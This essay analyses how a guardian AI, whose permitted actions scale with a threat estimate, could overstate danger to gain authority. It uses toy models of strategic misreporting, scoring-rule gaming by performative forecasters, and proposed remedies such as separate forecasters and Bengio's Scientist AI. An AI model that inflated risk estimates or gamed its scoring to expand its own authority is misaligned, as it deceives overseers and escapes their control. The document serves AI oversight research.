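# Separating threat forecasting from action in guardian AI

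## Why a guardian AI has a reason to overstate danger

A guardian AI is a powerful AI whose only job is to prevent catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or the release of a more dangerous AI. A natural way to limit it is to allow it to do little in quiet times and more when a disaster looks close. Its freedom to act then depends on the threat estimate, which is the probability that a defined catastrophe happens by a stated date. The forecaster, which supplies this estimate, can be an AI system, a panel of people or a market. If the guardian is its own forecaster, it has a reason to report more danger than the evidence supports, because a higher estimate gives it more freedom to act. The structural remedy is to assign the forecasting to a separate forecaster that gains nothing from a high estimate.

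### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an early and fairly detailed version of the guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The nanny would be smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes, and would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a very large number of robots. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence, and a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel meant it to give humanity more time before the Singularity, the point at which self-improving machines move beyond human control. His later journal article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), also considered a nanny that would hold the Singularity off forever.

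The case for building an AI nanny assumes that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, that nobody can in practice halt it, and that people will be less and less able to monitor it without help. It also assumes that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable even if it were possible, and Goertzel thinks a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.

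The main objection is to that last premise. To stop dangerous projects without doing harm, a nanny has to recognise danger, recognise harm done by its own interventions, keep to its goals while more capable than the people who set them, and accept correction when it has misread them. Those are most of the problems that anyone building a fully aligned AI would have to solve. Goertzel answers that the really hard problem is keeping goals stable while a system radically rewrites itself, which the nanny is instructed not to do. This is reasonable, but it doesn't make the goals any easier to specify, as Goertzel concedes. The nanny would also have the goal of listening to people who think it has misinterpreted its goals, and it might misinterpret that goal too.

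Goertzel's nanny also has duties that a guardian in the narrow sense lacks, such as helping to abolish disease and scarcity. But one of its restraints would suit a guardian well. The nanny is supposed to avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. Even this restraint loosens as the perceived threat rises, because what people oppose depends on how much danger they believe they are in. People who would never accept the seizure of every biology laboratory in an ordinary year might accept it in the week before an expected pandemic.

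### Impact penalties

A more formal restraint is the impact penalty, a charge against an AI's score for changing the world. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the hope behind it: an AI that would otherwise remake the world in pursuit of its goal will refrain simply because remaking the world is a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's overall objective as

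U = u − μR

where u is the task, R measures impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They measure R against the world in which nobody had successfully switched the AI on. In one version the designers pick a huge number of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and R is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI that took over the world would have trouble leaving all of them undisturbed.

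This was mostly theory for a long time. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to simple environments such as grid worlds, which are small simulated boards of squares. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since applied a related penalty to language-model agents, adjusting its weight according to observed losses.

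Limiting a guardian's impact is difficult because its job sometimes requires a large one. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an asteroid on course for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth would have a large impact. They propose using two AIs, one to supply the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each is designed to have low impact on the assumption that the other is switched off. Under that assumption the laser would miss whatever coordinate the AI gave, so each gives the correct one, and together they hit the asteroid. This works because people have already seen the asteroid and know exactly what they want done about it, whereas a guardian exists largely for threats that nobody has yet specified.

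A fixed penalty weight μ won't work either. Armstrong and Levinstein cap the task utility u, so success at the task can justify only a limited amount of impact. A μ high enough to rule out drastic action in ordinary times therefore also rules it out when an asteroid is approaching. The penalty has to fall as danger rises, so the guardian's authority, meaning the amount of impact it may have, has to depend on the threat estimate. But a false alarm that lowers the penalty could do serious harm. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that someone reducing μ step by step might see the AI do nothing for a million steps and then, on the next, skip past useful behaviour into dangerous behaviour.

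They also point out that the AI calculates R from its own probability estimates, and they are uneasy about what happens if it alters the part of itself that produces those estimates. A guardian that also supplied its own threat estimate would control a second such figure. It could gain room to act by understating its impact or overstating the threat.

### Scoring a forecast

Overseers could try to keep the guardian honest by grading its forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always gives an event's overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative.

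A common grade is the Brier score, which goes back to a paper on weather forecasting by Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For n yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (oᵢ − rᵢ)²

where rᵢ is the reported probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, the mark that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives for an unskilled predictor.

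The score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines. The calibration score is the average divergence between each forecast and the actual frequency of the event when the forecaster gave that forecast. The refinement score is the average divergence between those frequencies and the individual outcomes. It falls as the forecaster gets better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones.

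An invented example shows why the parts of a score matter. Suppose one warning in ten turns out to be real. A dull forecaster who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, where lower is better. A discerning forecaster can identify the fifth of the warnings that have an even chance of being real, says 50% for those and 0% for the rest, and scores 0.05. If the discerning forecaster inflates every 50% to 70%, the score worsens only to 0.058. That is still much better than the dull forecaster's score, so an overseer who looks only at the total will not notice the exaggeration.

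The attraction of the Brier score is that it rewards honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose the true risk is p and the report is r. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is r². The expected penalty is

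p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right is due to chance, and no report can reduce it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r = p. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes how economists have long used such rules to draw out people's real opinions. The proof assumes that the forecast does not change the outcome, but a warning can lead people to prevent the event. The proof also assumes that the forecaster has nothing at stake except the score.

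### A toy model of threat inflation

A guardian has something else at stake. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. The true risk is p and the guardian reports r. Authority grows in proportion to the report and is worth b·r to the guardian, while inaccuracy costs it c·(r − p)², the misreporting term of the Brier score multiplied by a weight c. The guardian's payoff is

b·r − c·(r − p)²

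Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives b = 2c(r − p), and so the best report is

r = p + b/(2c)

With p = 0.05, b = 0.2 and c = 1, the guardian reports 0.15, three times the true risk. It gets a reward of 0.02 for this report, compared with 0.01 for an honest one.

The value b can be positive even if the guardian has no lust for power. Suppose a guardian with more authority could cut a 5% risk of catastrophe to 1%. A system built only to prevent catastrophes would then achieve its goal better with that authority, and honestly reporting the risk as 5% may keep it from getting it. Goertzel answers worries about a corrupted nanny by saying that the maxim about absolute power describes human psychology and is not a law of intelligent systems. Even if he is right, an uncorrupted guardian could still have this reason to overstate danger.

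In the model, the guardian overstates the risk by the same amount, b/(2c), whatever the true risk is. If that amount is 10 percentage points, the guardian reports a 50% risk as 60%, which might barely affect anyone's decision, and a 1% risk as 11%, which might change the decision entirely. The distortion is therefore proportionally largest for low-probability catastrophes, which are the main reason to have a guardian.

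A larger accuracy penalty shrinks the bias. With c = 10 the report falls to 0.06, and with c = 100 to 0.051, but it stays above 0.05 as long as b is above zero. The bias persists under any smooth, strictly proper penalty, because such a penalty is flat at its minimum, the honest report. A small enough exaggeration therefore gains the AI more from extra authority than it loses to the penalty.

The guardian's permissions might instead rise all at once when its threat estimate reaches a set trigger. Suppose the trigger is 0.15, reaching it is worth 0.01 to the guardian, and c is again 1. The guardian then does best to report exactly 0.15 for any true risk between 0.05 and 0.15.

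In practice overseers would struggle to make c large, because they can penalise inaccuracy only by comparing forecasts with outcomes, and catastrophes are rare. Suppose a guardian forecasts a 15% risk on each of twenty independent questions where the true risk is 5%. On average, one of the events happens. But if the true risk were 15%, there would still be about an 18% chance of seeing at most one event, so the record would be weak evidence that the guardian had exaggerated. Overseers could instead try to subtract the bias, which works in the model if they know b and c exactly. They are unlikely to know b, because a report of 15% could come from a guardian that values authority when the true risk is 5%, or from one that does not when the true risk is 15%.

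The bias disappears only when b = 0, so the threat estimate should come from a separate forecaster that gains nothing from the guardian's authority.

Separation removes the bias that comes from motive, but not honest error. A forecaster with no stake may still say 15% when the evidence supports 5%, because its data are poor, its model of the threat is wrong or it learned from alarmist writing. In the model, the report is p + b/(2c) + e, where e is honest error, and separation removes only b/(2c). It might even increase e, because a guardian with worldwide surveillance may well know more about a threat than any outsider. If an outside forecaster relies on the guardian for evidence, some of the bias from motive returns.

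### Vetoing and authorising

How much these errors matter depends on what the estimate controls. Some systems can only veto, blocking any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm is above 1%. For such a system, the dangerous mistake is an estimate that is too low, because it lets a harmful action through. An estimate that is too high blocks a useful action. This is a nuisance, and may be a serious one, but the designers can accept a good deal of it for the sake of safety. When in doubt, they can ask several forecasters and use the highest estimate.

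For a guardian whose powers grow with danger, the same rule would be reckless. An estimate that is too low still leaves a catastrophe unopposed, but one that is too high now releases a powerful system to take drastic action against a threat that may not exist. Suppose each of ten forecasters has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm above the trigger. Acting on the highest estimate would wrongly release the guardian about 40% of the time, while acting on the lowest would keep it idle in a real emergency if even one forecaster put the danger below the trigger. Since errors in both directions are dangerous, designers need an accurate estimate, not one padded for caution.

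### Where an outside estimate could come from

The obvious candidate is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It has no robots and no powers to enlarge, but that does not guarantee b = 0. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such a system still needs goals of some kind to decide what information to gather, how to distil it and which of the countless possible answers to give. An oracle could still serve as the forecaster, but its builders would have to work to make it indifferent to the guardian's authority, as well as removing its ability to act.

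The proposed remedies go about this in different ways:

- Careful wording asks for the unmitigated risk, the probability of the catastrophe if the guardian does not act, so that a successful intervention does not make a good forecast look wrong.
- A disinterested predictor, such as the proposed Scientist AI, learns from training that never rewards it for what people do with its predictions.
- A counterfactual oracle earns its score only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer.
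- Rival forecasters compete on accuracy, so that each can gain when another exaggerates.
- An ensemble combines many forecasts so that their mistakes partly cancel, provided the forecasters do not all make the same ones.
- A human panel puts the estimate in the hands of people who stand to gain nothing from the guardian's powers.
- A prediction market lets anyone who thinks the threat estimate is too high bet against it and profit if they are right.

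## Wording the question the forecaster answers

A forecaster who knows that a guardian will read the answer could interpret "How likely is an engineered pandemic this year?" in three ways. The forecaster could estimate the chance of the pandemic allowing for whatever the guardian does about it, the unmitigated risk (the chance if the guardian did nothing), or a separate probability for each action the guardian might take.

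| Question | What it is good for | How overseers can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Planning by people who have no say over the guardian, such as hospitals deciding how many beds to keep free | Compare it with the outcome, which the forecast may itself have changed |
| What would happen if the guardian did nothing? | Deciding whether the danger justifies more authority | Compare it with the outcome, but only when the guardian did nothing |
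| What would happen under each possible action? | Choosing an action, or noticing that none would help | Compare it with the outcome, but only for the action the guardian took |

Epidemiologists faced a similar choice during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes forecasts of what will happen, which usually reach only a few weeks ahead, from projections of what would happen if, for example, vaccination reached a stated level. A guardian needs projections.

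### A forecast that defeats itself

Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening if the guardian does nothing and a 3% chance if it acts, and the guardian acts on any forecast above 10%. If overseers ask the forecaster what will happen, no forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 10% makes the risk 3% and any forecast at or below 10% leaves it at 30%. Updating the forecaster on its record wouldn't help. After forecasting 30%, it would observe catastrophes 3% of the time and switch to 3%, then observe them 30% of the time and switch back.

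A forecaster evaluated by the Brier score still has to report a probability. If q is the risk after the guardian has responded, the expected penalty for reporting r is q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

| Report | Guardian | Real risk | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | idle | 30% | 0.283 |
| 10% | idle | 30% | 0.250 |
| just above 10% | acts | 3% | 0.034 |
| 30% | acts | 3% | 0.102 |

The forecaster's best report is just above 10%, which matches neither the risk without the guardian nor the risk with it. The misreport is fairly harmless here because the guardian should act anyway.

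Now suppose the unmitigated risk is only 8% and everything else is the same. An honest forecast of 8% is accurate and doesn't trigger the guardian, and its expected penalty is about 0.074. A report just above 10% triggers the guardian, which lowers the risk to 3% and the expected penalty to about 0.034. The forecaster therefore more than halves its penalty by exaggerating. Exaggerating also lowers the penalty, though not always by half, for any unmitigated risk between about 3.5% and 10%.

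This forecaster gains nothing from the guardian's authority (its b is zero in the earlier toy model), but it still inflates the threat, because an event that almost certainly won't happen is easier to predict than one that might. Taking the forecast away from the guardian is therefore not enough if overseers ask what will happen and reward only accuracy.

### Fixed points

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts. A fixed point is a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, and ask whether proper scoring rules lead a forecaster to report one.

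Their example is a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, so that a forecast of p makes the real probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term vanishes at the fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The AI could publish any of the three and be right. At a fixed point the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer a calm bank to a probable run. The problem is worse if the AI can depart from the fixed points. An AI that cared only about its Brier score would then report that a run was certain, because reporting 100% pushes the real probability to 94.6% and reduces the expected penalty to 0.054. Its best report at the calm end is about 3%, with a penalty of 0.078.

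The problem extends beyond this example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the world's response to forecasts is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%. As in the toy model, a small misreport by itself barely lowers the forecaster's expected score. Here it raises the score overall by making the outcome a little more predictable.

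They also limit how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no question, the best report p satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| · |g(p)| / γ

Here f′(p) is the forecast's influence, meaning how far the real probability moves when the forecast moves slightly. g(p) is how quickly an accurate forecaster's expected score changes as the event becomes more or less likely, so it measures what the forecaster gains by making the world more predictable. The denominator γ measures how sharply the scoring rule penalizes misreports. Under the Brier score, the bound reduces to |f′(p)| · |p − ½|. If raising the forecast by one percentage point moves the real risk by a fifth of a point, a forecaster who reports 10% could be wrong by up to 8 points. The bound is loosest for forecasts near 0% or 100%, which includes forecasts of rare catastrophes. It also doesn't limit the error at a sharp trigger, where a tiny change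 in the forecast produces a sudden jump in the risk.

In simulations with simple linear responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors above 5 to 10% were common.

For a yes-or-no question, overseers who know a limit on the forecast's influence can build a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two thirds and a few cents at probabilities near one half. An AI trained that way might forecast badly where accuracy earned little reward.

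No proper scoring rule can do this for a question with three or more possible outcomes, such as "Will next year bring a pandemic, a nuclear war or neither?" Some error remains, and when the forecast's influence is small, the error is at least roughly proportional to it. Splitting the question into yes-or-no questions doesn't help if the same forecaster answers them all, because the sum of its scores is itself a proper scoring rule for the combined question.

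A continuous response guarantees at least one fixed point, but the outcome there may be poor. Suppose the guardian's authority rose gradually with the forecast, so that the risk fell in a straight line from 30% at a forecast of zero to 3% at a forecast of 30%. A forecast of about 16% would then be accurate, but the guardian would have left a 16% risk that it could have cut to 3%.

### Audits

Overseers might audit the forecaster as well as score it. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) models an audit that is more likely to catch a large misreport than a small one, and that penalizes the forecaster for any misreport it catches. Chan considers two ways a forecast can influence the outcome. In the drift model, the real probability moves towards the forecast, as when people who expect inflation rush to buy and so cause it. In the reversion model, an extreme forecast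 pulls the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home on election day.

In both models, every strictly proper scoring rule fails unless the real probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. A heavier audit penalty shrinks the error but never eliminates it. Suppose the real risk is 20% and drifts a fifth of the way towards the forecast. With the Brier score and an audit penalty of 1 in Chan's units, the forecaster's best report is about 16%. Multiplying the penalty by ten raises the best report to about 19.4%.

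The forecaster understates a small risk under drift and overstates it under reversion. Overseers therefore can't correct the bias unless they know how the world responds to forecasts, which is close to what they wanted to learn from the forecaster.

Chan's remedy is to pay the forecaster a flat fee, whatever its accuracy, and keep only the audit as an incentive. The forecaster's report then affects only its chance of failing the audit, which is lowest when it reports honestly. But the audit has to measure how far the report is from the true probability, and an auditor who knew that probability would not need a forecaster. Chan concedes this, and also that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. An audit seems most promising where lying leaves evidence, for instance if a forecaster's working notes give 8% and its published report gives 11%.

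### Asking what would happen otherwise

A simpler solution is to change the question. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses the "prophet's dilemma" of someone predicting Covid-19 cases. In its stylised version, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast puts the chance of many cases above one half, and distancing always works, so no single forecast can be right. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the policymakers do. Similarly, "30% if the guardian does nothing, 3% if it acts" stays true whether or not the guardian acts.

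This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action named in the question. A public forecast of a 30% risk might set off panic buying, or lead a terrorist group to bring its attack forward, even if the guardian did nothing. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* describes such reactions in war, where rebels may move to avoid detection and states may use more force to pre-empt the unrest that a model predicts. Overseers can keep the estimate confidential or include the other reactions in the question. Another option, which Boeken and colleagues mention and some Covid forecasters used, is to predict over periods too short for policy to change much. That is little help here, because the guardian needs enough warning to affect the outcome.

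The word "if" also needs care, because it can express either a correlation or a causal effect. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), which is asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes merely because a bad economy helped them win. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the standard notation for the difference. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to occur, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when somebody makes X occur.

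For a guardian, the gap could be large. Suppose half of all threats are mild, with a 2% risk of catastrophe if no one acts, and half are severe, with a 30% risk. The forecaster cannot tell them apart in advance, but the guardian will find out in time and act only on the severe ones. Catastrophe then follows in 2% of the cases where the guardian does nothing. If overseers held the guardian back in every case, it would follow in 16%. A forecaster asked for the risk "if the guardian does nothing" could therefore honestly answer 2% when the overseers wanted the 16% figure. It is safer to ask for the risk if the overseers switch the guardian off on a given date, whatever it has found by then. At least one commercial service already separates the two requests: FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to one function for conditions outside their control and to another for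 choices they make themselves.

Overseers also can't judge from the unmitigated risk alone whether the guardian would help. A 30% risk is a poor reason to release a guardian that could only cut it to 29%. To see how much the guardian could reduce the risk, overseers need a forecast for each action, but ordinary scoring rules can reward a forecaster for misreporting its forecasts for actions that nobody then takes.

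### Averted disasters and false alarms

Nobody observes the unmitigated risk when the guardian acts. The prevention problem is that a threat the guardian averted looks just like a false alarm afterwards.

Suppose two guardians each act on twenty warnings of a 30% risk. One has an accurate forecaster, and its interventions cut each risk from 30% to 3%. The other's forecaster overstates the risks, which are actually 3%, and its interventions have no effect. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.6 for each guardian, and each has about a 54% chance of seeing none. Their records would look alike even after twenty thousand warnings.

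Hospitals already have this problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds up, and the model appears to have overestimated the danger. The models that prompt the best treatment may therefore appear the least accurate, and hospitals may stop using them as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* likewise notes that if a model gets worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients after a hospital adopts it, this may be a sign that the model helped patients.

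Elections raise the same difficulty. If a market gives a candidate an 85% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have made the candidate's supporters complacent. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that observational data can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show how the election would have gone without the forecast.

This problem has partial solutions. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials in which randomly chosen hospitals use the model and others do not. Overseers of a guardian could do something similar with minor threats, or hide some forecasts from the guardian and score those. But few people would agree to leave a probable pandemic alone to collect data.

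Howerton and colleagues compared their Covid projections with reality only in the weeks when a scenario's assumptions had roughly held, which was 31% of the projected weeks, counting each scenario separately. Overseers could likewise score estimates of unmitigated risk when the guardian didn't act, but most of those estimates would be below the trigger. A forecaster could therefore score well by distinguishing 2% from 5% accurately, even if its estimates were very poor above 10%, the range in which the guardian acts.

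Other evidence doesn't depend on the outcome. If the guardian shuts down a laboratory because of a forecast, inspectors can check whether anyone was making a pathogen there. The inspectors would need to be independent of the guardian, because otherwise it could supply the evidence of its own success.

Overseers can also check whether a forecaster's answers fit together. If it gives a 20% chance that a group will obtain a pathogen and a 40% chance that the group will release the pathogen once obtained, it should give an 8% chance that the group will do both. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that the consistency of models' conditional probabilities correlated strongly with their Brier scores. Overseers can run these checks before the outcome is known, but the checks are better at catching confusion than bias, because a forecaster can exaggerate consistently.

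### Writing the question down

A usable question might read: *If the overseers switch the guardian off on 1 March, and governments and hospitals respond as they normally would, what is the probability that a laboratory-made pathogen will have killed at least 10,000 people by 31 August, according to the World Health Organization?*

The event should be a harm that people can count, because a vague event such as "a serious biological threat" leaves everyone free to decide afterwards whether it occurred. The question should also include assumptions about what everyone else is doing, because the risk without the guardian depends heavily on whether the police and health services are at work. These assumptions go out of date. In half of the 14 published rounds of Covid projections, a change of dominant variant led to major departures from the scenarios, and Howerton and colleagues put the average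 useful life of a scenario at 22 weeks. An estimate of unmitigated risk should therefore have an expiry date and lapse early if one of its assumptions fails.

The closing date matters as much as the event, since a probability means very little without a period. A steady 5% risk per month amounts to about 46% over a year. If the trigger is 10% and the guardian may choose the period, it can reach the trigger by asking about a longer one, even if every forecast is honest. The overseers should fix the period and the wording before anyone makes a forecast, and the guardian should have no part in either.

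The period also has to leave time to act. In *Strategic Warning*, Grabo describes a widely held idea among intelligence analysts that evidence of an attack improves as the attack nears, so the most definite warning comes in the last days or hours. A guardian that waited for such certainty might have only drastic options left.

The resolution source is the body that decides whether the event happened. The guardian should neither run it nor supply it with data, and the question should name a substitute in case it fails to report. These precautions are ordinary even when much less is at stake. Alexander complains that prediction markets constantly game their own resolution criteria.

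Early indicators help because catastrophes are too rare for overseers to score forecasts of them. Overseers can ask for the chance of an event that would come first, such as a theft from a high-security laboratory within three months, and then for the chance of catastrophe given that event. They can score the first answer when the three months end. The guardian's routine work should not affect the indicator, or the prevention problem returns on a smaller scale. The indicator should also be hard to hide, because attackers who learn which signs the forecaster watches will try not to produce them.

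### How well AI systems answer such questions

By late 2026 AI forecasters matched or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about what will happen. They seem to be weaker on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else did. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests human and AI forecasters, had found AI systems significantly worse at these questions, as if they did not quite understand the idea. Experts there still thought the systems were worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. The institute expected better measurements within a few months.

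Real history can't settle the matter because it happens only once. Researchers have instead used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-run civilisations trade and fight, because they can save a game, change one thing, play on from both versions and compare the results. Lee and colleagues tried two changes, giving a civilisation a new form of government or 500 extra gold. All nine models they compared made slightly better forecasts, on average, when told about the change. Lee and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations. More worryingly, the same project found that the models underestimated the chance of very low outcomes. At the longest horizons, they gave a civilisation's treasury only a 10% chance of falling below a certain level, but about half of the outcomes were below it.

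The largest test so far had less encouraging results. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, predict the effects of changes across 475 Freeciv worlds. Most of the models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they predicted its size poorly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer and 0 is the score for predicting no effect, nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 in the main setting, and the best, Opus 5, scored −0.08. The models overreacted to placebo changes, which made little or no difference to the game, moving their forecasts about as much as they did for real changes. Models that were better at plain forecasting were also not reliably better at predicting the effects of interventions. GLM-5.3 was the best at predicting quantities, but it did worse than several weaker forecasters at predicting whether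 an intervention would raise or lower them.

If this carries over to real threats, even an honest forecaster will inflate them. A forecaster that overreacts to hypothetical interventions will tend to exaggerate how much the guardian changes outcomes, making the guardian look more necessary than it is. Games are simpler than the real world, but Li and colleagues found that models' overall scores on their test correlated well with results on real-world forecasting leaderboards.

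The weakness looks at least partly fixable. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its score for the size of effects rose from −0.60 to +0.13. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found something similar when models predicted how much a proposed change would improve the results of AI research experiments. Records of past experiments improved the models' ranking of untried changes in all five test environments, raising the average rank correlation by 0.27. A guardian's forecaster would have few catastrophes to learn from, but it could have a long record of smaller interventions if somebody had written down what was expected of each and what followed.

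## Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

A well-worded question removes one reason for a forecaster to misreport a threat, but it may have others. Language models first learn to imitate text by people with ambitions and fears, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended, which the paper calls implicit agency. A forecaster with such goals might favour giving the guardian more authority.

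*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes the Scientist AI as an alternative to such agents. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal the same year, is developing it. Its core is a predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. The predictor is meant to forecast what people and AI systems will do without having goals of its own, much as a detective can predict a burglar's next move without wanting to steal anything.

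### Claims and facts

The developers would start by rewriting the training data, a process they call contextualisation. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer code and proven mathematical results go into the dataset as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, a claim on the Flat Earth Society's website becomes the true statement that the society made it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" become records that somebody said them.

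The predictor then has to infer which claims are true. When a source claims x, training makes the predictor evaluate "x is true" as one possible explanation for the claim. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be good explanations because a single fact can account for what many unconnected sources said.

This matters for a guardian because much writing about catastrophes is alarming. Suppose the evidence so far puts the risk of a pandemic at 5%, and an alarming article would appear with probability 90% if the pandemic were coming and 60% if it were not. Seeing the article should raise the estimate only to about 7%. Ten such articles should raise it to about 75% if their authors worked independently, but only to about 7% if nine of them copied the first. A model trained to imitate the articles might just reproduce their alarming tone. The Scientist AI would have a record of who wrote each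 article and when, so it might detect the copying.

Much depends on the quality of this rewriting. Bengio and colleagues say what it must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it.

### The training target

The predictor trains towards a Bayesian posterior:

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context and D is the fixed dataset. P₀ is the prior, which gives every possible causal model of the world a starting weight, higher for simpler models. Weight then shifts to the models that explain the data well. The training loss is zero only if all the predictor's answers match this posterior.

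Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends only on the prior, the data and the range of models considered, and not on the answer's consequences. Such an answer can still be wrong.

A second component, the Explainer, helps with hard questions by proposing statements that might bear on the answer, such as "the group has bought a fermenter" or "the group has a trained microbiologist". The predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several sets of them. Overseers can read the statements to see roughly why a threat estimate is high. The Explainer may propose misleading arguments, but the predictor still has to evaluate them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to a proof system, in which a reliable checker can make good use of advice from an untrusted source.

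### Consequence-invariant training

Training is consequence-invariant if the model is never rewarded or selected based on the consequences of using its predictions. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between saved versions of the predictor based on how their forecasts turned out in use. Outcomes may enter a later dataset as ordinary records, but only to train a later predictor.

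A guardian's overseers would find this rule hard to keep. After running two versions of a forecaster for a year, they would naturally want to keep the one whose warnings were followed by fewer disasters. That version might have achieved its record by exaggerating threats, which made the guardian act more often. Keeping it would select for exaggeration even if no one had trained it to exaggerate.

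If the overseers keep the rule, it removes both incentives for threat inflation described so far. Training gives the predictor no reason to value the guardian's authority, so b in the earlier toy model should be zero. Training also doesn't reward the predictor for making the world more predictable, which was the incentive that led an earlier forecaster to report an 8% risk as just above 10%.

A predictor with no stake in the outcome still has to allow for the effects of its forecasts. LawZero handles this by having the predictor answer questions of the form "If the system released the figure q, how likely would the event be?" Separate software, called the scaffold, then looks for a fixed point, meaning a value of q that equals the predictor's answer. In the 8% example, the only fixed point is 8%, so the scaffold releases that figure.

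When there are several fixed points, someone has to choose a rule for picking one. In the earlier example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to prefer the least harmful, presumably 10%, as long as its criteria are explicit and people have audited them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits least about the future. That rule would probably pick 60%, and publishing that forecast would make a run six times as likely as publishing 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that getting accurate answers to these "if the system released q" questions is still an open problem.

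Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. For any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, training should treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike.

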